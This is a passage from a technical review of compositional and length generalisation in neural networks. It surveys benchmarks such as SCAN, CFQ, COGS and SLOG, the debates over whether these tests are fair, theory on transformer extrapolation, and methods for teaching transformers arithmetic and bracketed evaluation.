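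### Testing models that have seen most of the web

A test made of sketches can't measure how a model handles an unfamiliar style if the model was trained on many sketches. *LAION-C* (2025) therefore introduced a benchmark designed for vision models trained on web-scale data. *OODBench* (2026) introduced one for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. It uses an automated procedure to find out-of-distribution cases in existing data, so researchers can extend it to new sources with little manual work.

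*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, reports that most tests of these models still use everyday photographs, short captions and generic questions, and warns that models that score well on them may do much worse on medical images, charts, documents and screenshots. It also describes tests that alter a small detail in a picture so that the right answer changes, for instance by swapping the colours of two objects or editing a number in a chart. Models often fail to change their answer. Such tests are especially useful when outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, because a model that has memorised the original chart will get the edited one wrong.

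## 2018 to 2026: tests of new combinations, from SCAN to COGS

When researchers train a network from scratch on a small artificial language, they know exactly which combinations are new to it. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) used such a language to test recurrent networks of the kind that then dominated machine translation.

The SCAN dataset contains 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network has to turn each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. *Twice* and *thrice* are operations over a variable in Marcus's sense.

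Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs on several divisions of the commands into training and test sets.

| Commands held back for testing | Best average score |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the training data included "jump" on its own many times, along with commands such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". This requires what Hadley called strong systematicity, except that the test has no nested sentences.

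"Turn left" was much easier because its action also occurs in other commands. "Walk left", for instance, becomes LTURN WALK, so the networks were trained to produce LTURN in longer sequences, whereas they had only produced JUMP alone. In one network, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but that of "jump" was not close to any other command's. Unlike "boy" in Elman's experiment, "jump" shared no contexts with similar words.

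The networks did better as their training included more combinations with "jump". With eight of them in training, the best network got 38.3% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Even networks with good scores made odd errors. One that had nearly mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

SCAN is also an unusually limited language, with only four verbs that behave like *jump*. When Patel and colleagues added more verbs in 2022, Transformers scored almost perfectly on the "jump" test. Bastings and colleagues had already argued in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Each action depends little on the actions around it, so a simple model can do well without combining meanings in any interesting way.

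### CFQ: familiar atoms in unfamiliar compounds

Holding back one verb tests only one kind of new combination. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues wanted a general measure of how new the combinations in a test set are. They call the basic elements atoms and the combinations compounds. For a network trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the question "Who produced Inception?" contains familiar atoms in a new compound.

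Let $p_k$ be the share of atom or compound $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. $\alpha$ is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes whether a compound occurs in training matter more than how often. Suppose a compound makes up half the test set. It adds 0.5 to the sum if it also makes up half the training set, 0.34 if it makes up only 1%, and nothing if it is absent. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a compound that made up 1% of the training set would add only 0.07.

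Keysers and colleagues then built CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films, that a network must translate into database queries. A program generated the questions from 443 rules, which serve as the atoms. When they split the questions at random, three kinds of network scored 97% to 99%. When they split them to maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02, the same networks scored 15% to 19%. The most common mistake was to leave out part of the question, such as the adjective *female*.

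Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for more than 80% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for at most 22%. Keysers and colleagues concluded that compound divergence captured the main difficulty, but later work on SCAN casts doubt on this.

### COGS: hedgehogs, and cakes on plates

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to ordinary English. A network reads a sentence and writes its meaning in a logical notation. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

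`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, and the asterisk marks *the*. The hedgehog is the agent of the eating, and the cake is the theme, the thing the eating affects.

The 24,155 training examples in COGS have deliberate gaps, and a separate test set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap. Transformers and LSTMs (an improved type of recurrent network) scored 96% to 99% on new sentences like those in training, but only 16% to 35% on sentences that fell in the gaps. Scores on the gaps also varied considerably between copies of a network that differed only in their random seed.

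Eighteen of the 21 generalisation cases in COGS test lexical generalisation, in which a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it did not occur in training. For example, *hedgehog* appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three cases test structural generalisation, which requires a new arrangement of phrases. In one, prepositional phrases modify only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but modify subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two have phrases or clauses nested more deeply than in any training sentence.

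Networks scored close to zero on the structural cases. In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022), Yao and Koller called these a more thorough test of human-like language use and compared the lexical cases to filling in templates.

The two nesting cases are poor evidence about grammar, however, because deeply nested sentences are long and their logical forms contain position numbers that never occurred in training. A network that writes each number as a separate symbol then has the problem Marcus described for untrained output units. The "cake on the table" case is therefore the only structural case in COGS that an ordinary network has a realistic chance of passing.

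### Training details, notation and extra data

Part of the original failure came from how the networks were set up. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised a Transformer's COGS score from 35% to 81% by changing settings such as the scale of its embeddings and when training stopped. On SCAN, encoding the distances between words instead of their absolute positions gave a perfect score on longer sequences, provided training included sequences of up to 26 actions. These changes usually made no visible difference on test cases from the training distribution, so a developer who checked only those cases would not know which settings to choose.

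A network that scores 81% on COGS may still fail every structural case, because passing all 18 lexical cases and none of the structural ones would give a score of 86%. One network, trained through meta-learning to recombine words, scored over 99% on the lexical cases and 0% on the structural ones.

The notation of the logical forms also affects accuracy. Because no subject in the training set has a prepositional phrase, the logical forms never link one to the low position numbers that belong to subjects. In *ReCOGS* (2023), Wu, Manning and Potts moved some phrases to the front of sentences and inserted filler words such as *um*. Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects rose from 0% to 20.5%. These changes did not alter the sentences' meanings, so part of the original failure was unrelated to understanding meaning.

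Other researchers generated extra training examples automatically. One method replaces a word with an invented copy, so that "walk left twice" also yields "walk2 left twice". Another swaps fragments that occur in the same contexts. These methods can raise scores considerably, but some succeed by recreating sentences from the test set, so the network no longer has to generalise to them.

### Too few kinds of noun phrase

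*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) offers a different explanation for the gap between words and structures. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase: a name, a simple phrase such as "a cat", and a phrase such as "a cat on a mat". COGS therefore gives a network plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable but very little that noun phrases are. Moisio and colleagues call the number of ways to build a type of phrase its type diversity.

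The training sentences gained new kinds of noun phrase, but never a prepositional phrase attached to a subject. Each row of the table also includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Addition to the training sentences | Example | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | a cat on a mat (objects only) | 1.7% |
| Phrases with *-ing* verbs, in subjects | a dog eating a bone | 6.2% |
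| The same, in objects | a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | a big dog | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | a small mouse that walked | 55.4% |
| Plurals | big dogs | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | a mouse that will walk | 73.3% |
| Two invented phrase types | big dogs a1 a bone | 92.4% |

Two comparisons support their explanation. Adding 60% more sentences of the original kinds made no difference, so the amount of data was not the cause. Adding sentences in new tenses, which do not create new kinds of noun phrase, had a small effect that was well within the variation between random seeds.

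An earlier experiment also indicates why diversity helps. Accuracy was 32.0% when phrases like "a dog eating a bone" appeared in both subjects and objects, but 0.2% when they appeared only in subjects. If unfamiliar position numbers were the main obstacle, the phrases in subjects should have been enough. The network apparently needed examples of the new phrases in the same position as "a cat on a mat" before it treated them as the same type.

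Moisio and colleagues repeated the test on 120 versions of SCAN, varying the number of verbs, verb-phrase structures and larger command structures. Accuracy rose from between 0% and 3% when there was little diversity in the type of element being tested to between 60% and 90% when there was much more. Words had no clear advantage over structures.

These results also conflict with the conclusion of Keysers and colleagues that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises. Adding variety to the training set increased its compound divergence from the fixed test set, but accuracy rose too. The measure doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a high divergence can reflect either a test that demands more generalisation or training data that give broader support for generalisation.

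The evidence is strong that the near-zero COGS score reflected the data and not a fixed limit of Transformers, but it does not show that Transformers learn an exact rule. The last 19 points came from invented phrases that link two nouns with a meaningless word, much as a preposition would, so they may have made the test easier more directly. Accuracy on some structures also barely improved. On SLOG, a harder successor to COGS, Moisio and colleagues raised accuracy on relative clauses in subjects only from 0% to 1.8% by diversifying the noun phrases. Their changes to the notation and the data together raised the SLOG average from 27.7% to 47.7%.

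### Whether the structural tests are fair

No COGS training sentence uses a phrase like "the cake on the plate" as a subject, so perhaps a network shouldn't be expected to guess that it can be one. In 2019, Geiger and colleagues proposed a standard of fairness based on a simple learner that stores every pairing of an operation with a kind of input. A training set is fair if it contains every pairing this learner needs. By this standard, the hedgehog test is fair because all simple noun phrases have the same logical form, but the cake test is unfair because a noun phrase with a prepositional phrase has a different form.

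Jabbar and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that the difference between the two tests is fundamental and that the cake test is not well posed. They made a lexical test harder by removing the contexts that the test word shared with similar words, and made the structural test easier by adding examples of the missing structure to the training set.

Moisio and colleagues reply that these experiments show only that some tests are harder than others. They also point out that Geiger and colleagues present their standard as sufficient for fairness but then treat it as necessary. People can understand a sentence whose subject has a structure that is new to them, so Moisio and colleagues think it reasonable to ask the same of a network that is meant to generalise as people do.

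In *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026) make the disagreement more precise by calculating, without training any network, which COGS test sentences follow from the training data under various assumptions. If a learner keeps every grammatical position separate, none of the sentences that move a noun such as *hedgehog* to a new role follow from the data, and only 2.5% of those with a prepositional phrase in the subject do. If the learner treats agents, themes and recipients as interchangeable and ignores where in the sentence they are embedded, the figures rise to at least 99.8% and 92.0%.

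Both tests therefore depend on much the same assumption, so it is hard to call the difference between them fundamental. The hedgehog test meets the standard of Geiger and colleagues because that standard already lets the learner treat simple noun phrases as one class. Whether the cake test is fair then depends on which inductive bias one expects of a learner. It is a reasonable test of whether a network shares the human bias, but a network that fails it has not necessarily made a bad inference from its data. Kim and Linzen describe the test as a simplification of what children face.

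### Built-in grammar and pretrained models on SLOG

One way to supply the bias is to build in a grammar, as *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) recommends. In the AM-Parser, a neurosymbolic system, a network assigns a type to each word and hand-written rules combine them by type. In 2023, Li, Donatelli and colleagues compared the AM-Parser with ordinary networks on SLOG, which tests 17 kinds of structural generalisation. The ordinary networks included T5 and LLaMA, which had already been trained on large amounts of text.

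Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, added a system that learns how to combine neighbouring words.

| SLOG test | AM-Parser | Wei's system | T5 | LLaMA | Transformer trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 kinds | 70.8% | 67.3% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 27.1% |
| Prepositional phrases nested 5 to 12 deep | 100% | 100% | 16.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Prepositional phrases in subjects | 57.6% | 0% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 0% |
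| Relative clauses like "the cat that Emma gave a cake to" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Questions like "What did Emma say that the cat found?" | 0% | 0% | 24.9% | 3.0% | 4.9% |

The built-in rules handle nesting almost perfectly. But the AM-Parser fails on every relative clause of the type in the fourth row, because its rules can't express them.

Wei's system depends less on hand-written rules, but more than the title suggests. A conventional parser built on such rules supplies its training targets and turns its output into logical forms. When Wei divided two of the 17 test categories into finer grammatical patterns, the system got each pattern either entirely right or entirely wrong. Wei attributes many of the failures to the lack of any questions in the training data. That explanation is doubtful, because Moisio and colleagues list questions such as "What did Emma eat?" among SLOG's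 training examples.

Pretraining helps less consistently. Jabbar and colleagues found that pretrained models had no trouble with prepositional phrases in the subjects of COGS sentences, yet T5 scored 0.8% on them in SLOG. T5 had surely read many such sentences, but not their translations into SLOG's notation, so familiarity with a structure in text may not be enough to translate it correctly.

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After ordinary training on each task, Llama and Qwen scored 81% and 82% on COGS, and 81% and 79% on the hardest splits of CFQ, where the networks of 2019 had scored below 20%. They scored only 12% and 18% on SCAN's longer sequences, no better than the best small recurrent network of 2017. Fu and Liu then had the models generate several answers to each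 question and rewarded the better ones, which raised COGS scores by one to three points and roughly doubled Llama's score on longer SCAN sequences, to 23%. Both models date from 2024 and are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so these results are weak evidence about what the leading models can do.

Researchers still disagree about whether Transformers have a deeper limit. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) conjectures that structural generalisation is hard for purely neural networks, but notes that the field lacks the formal definition needed to prove it. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) argues that Transformers can handle the COGS structural cases but have difficulty learning to do so, as Marcus had argued about copying.

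### Behaviour and representation

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that minds have structured representations, whereas SCAN, CFQ and COGS measure only whether a network's answers are right. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) call the first representational systematicity and the second behavioural systematicity, and warn against inferring one from the other.

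A network may pass a test by a trick that does not require structured representations, or it may have such representations and fail to use them. Vegner and colleagues describe a Transformer whose internal activity contained a task's hidden variables. It still failed on new combinations of those variables until researchers added a second network that took the variables as input.

Some benchmarks also test less systematicity than they appear to. By Hadley's levels, SCAN's random split probably tests only weak systematicity, since the training set is likely to include every simple command in every position. The "jump" split and COGS are meant to test strong systematicity. For a pretrained model, however, people outside the developer can't tell which level a test reaches unless they know which positions each word occupied in the model's training text.

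Sun and colleagues found in 2023 that these benchmarks do not rank models in roughly the same order, which suggests that they don't all measure one general ability. A high score is therefore best read as evidence that a model can handle one kind of new combination, in one notation, after training on particular data.

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tested whether the internal representations of small Transformers trained on SCAN-like commands were related to how well they generalised. They measured how well a simple function could predict the representation of a phrase such as "jump twice" from those of its parts. When they added varying amounts of meaningless words to the training commands, this measure accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on longer combinations. Training the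 networks to do better on the measure also improved their accuracy. But An and Du define the representation of the phrase as the average of the representations of its two words, which makes a good prediction weaker evidence of composition.

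## 2018 to 2026: larger numbers and longer inputs

Some tests of new combinations, including one of the SCAN tests, also make the input longer, so it can be hard to tell whether the new combination or the extra length caused a failure. Size is easier to study by itself. Researchers train a network on small numbers or short sequences, then test it on larger or longer ones that follow the same rule. They can often say exactly what a correct solution requires, so theory has advanced further on this kind of generalisation than on most others.

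### Curves that turn into straight lines

The output of a ReLU network, whose $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero, must eventually follow a straight line as the input moves further in any one direction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. Straight lines fitted to the outputs of trained networks beyond the data accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that the slope in any direction away from zero approaches a constant for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in very small steps.

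Suppose a network trained on inputs between −2 and 2 computes $x^2$ perfectly in that range. At 2 the curve has a height of 4 and a slope of 4, so a network that continues in a straight line from there computes $4 + 4(x-2)$. It gives 8 instead of 9 at 3, 36 instead of 100 at 10, and 396 instead of 10,000 at 100. More examples between −2 and 2 would not help, because the network already fits that part of the curve.

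ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions well, but only if the training data extend in every direction from zero. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when one input had the same value in every training example. Marcus's training data had this flaw. Copying is a linear function, but he trained on even binary numbers, so the last digit was always 0.

### Building in the right nonlinearity

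One remedy is to choose an activation function $\sigma$ that resembles the target function. A network with one hidden layer extrapolated quadratic functions well when its units squared their inputs. A deeper network of such units did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers such as $x^4$.

A more useful remedy is to build in the curved part of a calculation, so that the network only has to learn the straight-line part. Consider the problem of finding the shortest route from a starting point to every town on a map. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates the distance to each town $u$ by comparing the routes through its neighbours $v$:

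$$d(u) = \min_v \,[\,d(v) + w(v,u)\,]$$

Here $w(v,u)$ is the length of the road from $v$ to $u$. If one neighbour is 3 km from the start and 4 km from the town, and another is 5 km from the start and 1 km from the town, the totals are 7 km and 6 km, so the shortest distance is 6 km. Addition is a straight-line function and works just as well for roads of 400 km, but taking the minimum is not a straight-line function.

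Xu and colleagues tested this with graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a map or other graph. Networks built to take the minimum over a node's neighbours extrapolated well to new graphs and road lengths, while those that added up the neighbours' contributions had to learn to approximate the minimum and extrapolated poorly.

Changing the input can have the same effect. A network that predicted how objects move under gravity did better on unfamiliar masses and distances when the researchers calculated each object's gravitational pull and supplied it as an input. This added no new information, but the network then had only a linear relationship to learn. Both remedies require someone to know which nonlinearity the task needs. Marcus had made the same complaint about hand-picked features.

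In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) had tried to provide more general tools for arithmetic. Their unit represents a number by its level of activity, and learned gates determine which built-in arithmetic operations it applies. To multiply, it can add logarithms and convert the result back. For example, the base-10 logarithms of 100 and 1,000 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, the logarithm of 100,000. They reported that networks with these units often handled numbers orders of magnitude larger than those in training.

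In Marcus's terms, the unit has one node per variable and a fixed set of operations over it. But training still has to find the right gates, and *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) describes problems with the unit's design, training and interpretability.

### Unfamiliar positions and diluted attention

Longer sequences cause two problems for transformers, one of which concerns position. Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens, so designers usually add a position encoding. An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector. If every training sequence has at most 40 tokens, training never adjusts the vector for position 41, much as training never adjusted the weights from Marcus's inactive input unit. A relative encoding instead represents the distance between two tokens, but longer sequences also contain longer distances than any in the training data.

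The other problem is that attention spreads out. A head turns its scores into shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax, so every extra token takes a little of the total. If the right token scores $\mu$ higher than each of the others, its share among $L$ tokens is

$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,e^{-\mu}}$$

With $\mu = 5$, the right token gets 94% of the attention among 10 tokens, 60% among 100 and 13% among 1,000. It still has the highest score, but the other tokens together take a growing share of the attention. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives a general version of this formula and finds the same pattern in trained models: attention still peaks at the correct distance, but the peak gets lower. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution is inevitable for any head whose scores stay within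 fixed limits.

A simple fix is to multiply the scores by a number that grows with the logarithm of the length. In the example, multiplying by $0.4 \ln L$ raises the right token's share among 1,000 tokens from 13% to 99.9%. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dilution as the reason language models fail to find the right document among a million tokens, and tries this fix among others. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) instead replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens no attention. It also notes that dilution is not the only obstacle.

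### Sorting tasks by the memory they need

Some failures may have more to do with memory than with attention. To test this, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to perform them.

A machine checking a string's parity (whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s) only has to remember "even" or "odd", however long the string is. Reversing a string requires a stack, a pile from which the machine can remove only the top item. Repeating a string in its original order requires something like a tape, on which the machine can move back and forth.

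Delétang and colleagues compared transformers with recurrent networks, including LSTMs and versions with an added stack or tape. They trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 41 to 500. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that each design's best run got right. Guessing would score 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks.

| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape |
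|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fixed | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a string | Stack | 62 | 61 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeating a string | Tape | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| Binary addition | Tape | 50 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 100 |
| Binary multiplication | Tape | 50 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 59 |
| Sorting | Tape | 28 | 99 | 92 | 78 | 71 |

The recurrent networks mostly fit the hierarchy, and extra training data did not make up for missing memory. The stack network learned the textbook method for reversal, putting each symbol on the stack and then taking them off. A stack or tape can store any symbol, so it is similar to the registers that Marcus proposed.

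Transformers do not fit the hierarchy. They failed at parity, one of the simplest tasks, but succeeded at sorting, where the order of the input doesn't matter. Delétang and colleagues suspected that position encodings were the cause, but they tried five ways of handling position and none solved the problem. The transformer's internal activity on sequences of 50 symbols resembled its activity on sequences of 40, but looked completely different on sequences of 150. These results cover only the weights that ordinary training found, so they don't establish what the same designs could do with other weights.

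### Programs that are simple for a transformer

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a ranking of tasks specifically for transformers. They used RASP, a programming language in which each basic step corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. Programs can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, RASP-L, also forbids most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of a sequence, because a network is unlikely to learn a way to do this that works at every length.

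They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can perform it.
3. The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works in training but fails on longer inputs.

Copying illustrates the second condition. If no symbol occurs twice, the program can look in the original string for the symbol it has just written, then write the one that follows. This works at any length, and transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. But if the string is *abaab*, the symbol after *a* may be *a* or *b*, so the program has to keep track of its exact position. Transformers failed to copy strings of this kind that were longer than those they were trained on.

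Counting, sorting and finding the most common symbol also have short programs, and transformers generalised on all three. Zhou and colleagues could not find a simple program for parity or ordinary addition, and on these tasks transformers did no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than the training inputs. Transformers also failed to generalise on counting when every training sequence had the same length, as expected from the third condition.

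However, the existence of a short program may not be enough. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large, randomly initialised transformer starts with a chaotic mixture of computations, so it may not easily find the short program. The original conjecture was also hard to test rigorously, because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists.

### What the formal theory proves

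Huang, Yang and colleagues turned part of the conjecture into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). They imagine a learner that sees the right answer for every input up to length $n/2$ and picks a transformer that fits all of them and is nearly as simple as possible. They prove that, for a certain class of tasks, this transformer will also be right on inputs up to length $n$, if $n$ is large enough.

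The proof works by elimination. If a task belongs to the class, the learner never needs a transformer above some fixed level of complexity, which leaves only a finite number of possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training data include all those lengths, only correct algorithms remain. In Marcus's puzzle about the number 7, training on even numbers alone could never eliminate the wrong rule, because that rule gives the right answer for every even number.

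The class includes every task that a program in the language C-RASP can perform. These programs mainly count things and compare the counts. To decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, for example, a program counts each and compares the totals. The class excludes copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length. In a transformer of the relevant kind, the number of bits that can pass from the first half of an input to the second is at most proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Copying 1,000 random binary digits requires 1,000 bits, while the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is only about 10. Whatever the constant of proportionality, a long enough string will exceed the limit.

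Huang and colleagues assume much more than a developer can guarantee. Their learner fits every short input perfectly and searches all possible transformers, whereas real training uses a sample and gradient descent. They also assume that the algorithm works the same way wherever the task starts in a longer text, and they multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length to prevent attention from being diluted. The theorem does not specify how large $n$ has to be.

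Huang and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on sequences of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, the transformers generalised on the 13 that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four, as predicted.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they agree on all longer inputs too. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that making a transformer larger or giving it more examples often does little to help it generalise to longer inputs.

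C-RASP did less well in a broader comparison. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. C-RASP's predictions were correct for 13 of the 16 tasks, more than those of any of the six rival theories. But the transformers failed on 10 of the tasks, so always predicting failure would have been right 10 times. One of C-RASP's wrong predictions was that transformers could not learn to find an earlier copy of a symbol and report what followed it. They learned this and generalised to larger inputs, because attention can look up particular content, whereas C-RASP can only count.

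### Teaching a transformer to add

Binary addition was among the failures in that comparison, although Altabaa and colleagues tried three model sizes and nine ways of handling position. Other researchers have made more progress by presenting the problem differently.

Digit order matters because a transformer normally writes its answer from left to right, but the first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the question. For example, 381 + 619 is 1000, while 381 + 618 is 999. If the model writes the answer backwards, each new digit depends only on two digits of the question and a carry, which the model can work out from the previous column.

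The model also has to find the right two digits to add. Zhou and colleagues therefore put a letter before each digit to mark its column, as in a3b8c1 + a6b1c9. With these markers and reversed answers, most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every column. Models that wrote answers in the usual order failed on these long carries unless the training data included many of them.

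*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), by a different team, Zhou, Alon and colleagues, reported that transformers trained to add numbers of up to 40 digits could add numbers of 100 digits, 2.5 times the training length. Success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Some models were nearly perfect at 100 digits, while others trained in the same way scored 0% at 90.

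McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, replaced the letters with "Abacus embeddings", which mark each digit's position within its number. The units digits of both numbers and of the answer get the same position vector, as do the tens digits, so the model can line up the columns. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, models reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit addition, and some could add 120-digit numbers.

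The model still has to learn the vectors for the later columns. McLeish and colleagues therefore started the numbering at a random point between 1 and 100 in training, so a 20-digit number could use any vector up to 119. Every column of a 100-digit number then has a trained position vector, though the model must apply its method to many more columns than before.

### Writing down steps and repeating layers

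Parity has no separate columns to line up, but a model can solve it by writing intermediate steps, known as a scratchpad. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues had transformers record whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd each time they reached another 1. The model then only had to update the last entry, and most models trained on more than 35 digits were perfect on 50. A scratchpad can also make a task harder if its steps are unnatural for a transformer, as it did when models had to find the most common symbol.

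*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) applies the idea to any algorithm. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that changes one symbol on a tape at a time. Transformers learned to predict the next state of randomly generated Turing machines on tapes of up to 50 symbols, and often made almost no errors on longer tapes. But the training data include each step, so the model doesn't have to discover the algorithm from questions and answers.

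Models can fail on longer numbers even when a calculator does the arithmetic. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba, a model that reads its input in sequence instead of using attention, to send 5-digit additions to a calculator. The model was perfect on 5-digit numbers but generalised little or not at all to longer ones, presumably because it still had to copy the numbers into the calculator command.

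A looped transformer performs extra steps internally by running the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) showed that one short program, repeated $n+1$ times, can add two $n$-digit binary numbers. In outline, the program adds each column without carrying, moves the carries one place to the left, and repeats. For 1011 + 0110 (11 + 6 in decimal), it works as follows.

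| Repetition | Sum without carries | Carries still to add |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1011 | 0110 |
| 1 | 1101 | 0100 |
| 2 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 3 | 0001 | 10000 |
| 4 | 10001 | 0 |

The answer is 10001, which is 17 in decimal. Longer numbers need more repetitions but no new rule. During training, Fan and colleagues gave the model the final answer and the number of repetitions, but none of the intermediate results. The model generalised much better than an ordinary transformer if it ran for the right number of steps. In a comparison in *Position as Probability* (2025), accuracy on addition fell to zero with too few or too many steps. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) therefore tries to teach the model when to stop. It trains the model on numbers with fewer than 20 digits and tests it on numbers with 20 to 60.

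Looping also works well with better position information. When McLeish and colleagues added looping to Abacus embeddings and fed the original question back in at every layer, accuracy on numbers longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, rose from 92.9% to 99.1%. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that large increases in length are still hard to achieve reliably.

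### Perfect generalisation with 280 parameters

In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) achieved perfect generalisation by building in much more structure. Their looped transformers repeat a four-step process to evaluate expressions with nested brackets, such as ((2 + 3) * 4), keeping only the last digit of each result.

1. The model adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing bracket, which identifies the most deeply nested parts of the expression.
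2. It separates these parts, so that attention in one cannot reach another.
3. It works out the value of each part, such as 5 for (2 + 3).
4. It puts that value in place of the part and leaves the rest of the expression unchanged.

The example becomes (5 * 4) and then 0, the last digit of 20. The model stops when no brackets are left.

Ito and colleagues trained models on expressions with one or two levels of nesting and tested them on 3 to 30 levels. The models were 100% accurate on arithmetic, true-or-false logic and list operations, with inputs of up to 41,389 tokens. The arithmetic model had only 924 learned parameters, the logic model 280 and the list model 4,416. All ten training runs succeeded on arithmetic, and nine of ten succeeded on each of the other two tasks.

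Training determined which tokens count as brackets, which tokens attend to which, and what each operation does. The researchers built in the counting, the separation of parts, the replacement step and the stopping rule. They also restricted the model to exact, discrete values, so small errors could not build up. In effect, the design includes a place that can hold the value of any bracketed expression and a procedure that treats every such place alike. This is close to what Marcus meant by a variable and an operation over it.

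To test whether the brackets alone made the tasks easy, Ito and colleagues trained ordinary looped transformers in the same way and supplied the number of repetitions to use. On arithmetic, the runs that learned the training depths scored between 10% and 23% at three levels of nesting, where guessing would score 10%. Success therefore depended on the extra structure, at least with so little training data.

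The design also limits what the model can do. The model needs every bracket written out, and it ignores the order of the items within a bracket, so it would give the same answer for 5 − 3 and 3 − 5. Ito and colleagues also say the design does not directly support long addition with carrying.

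## 2023 to 2026: training a network to recombine, and whether that meets the 1988 challenge

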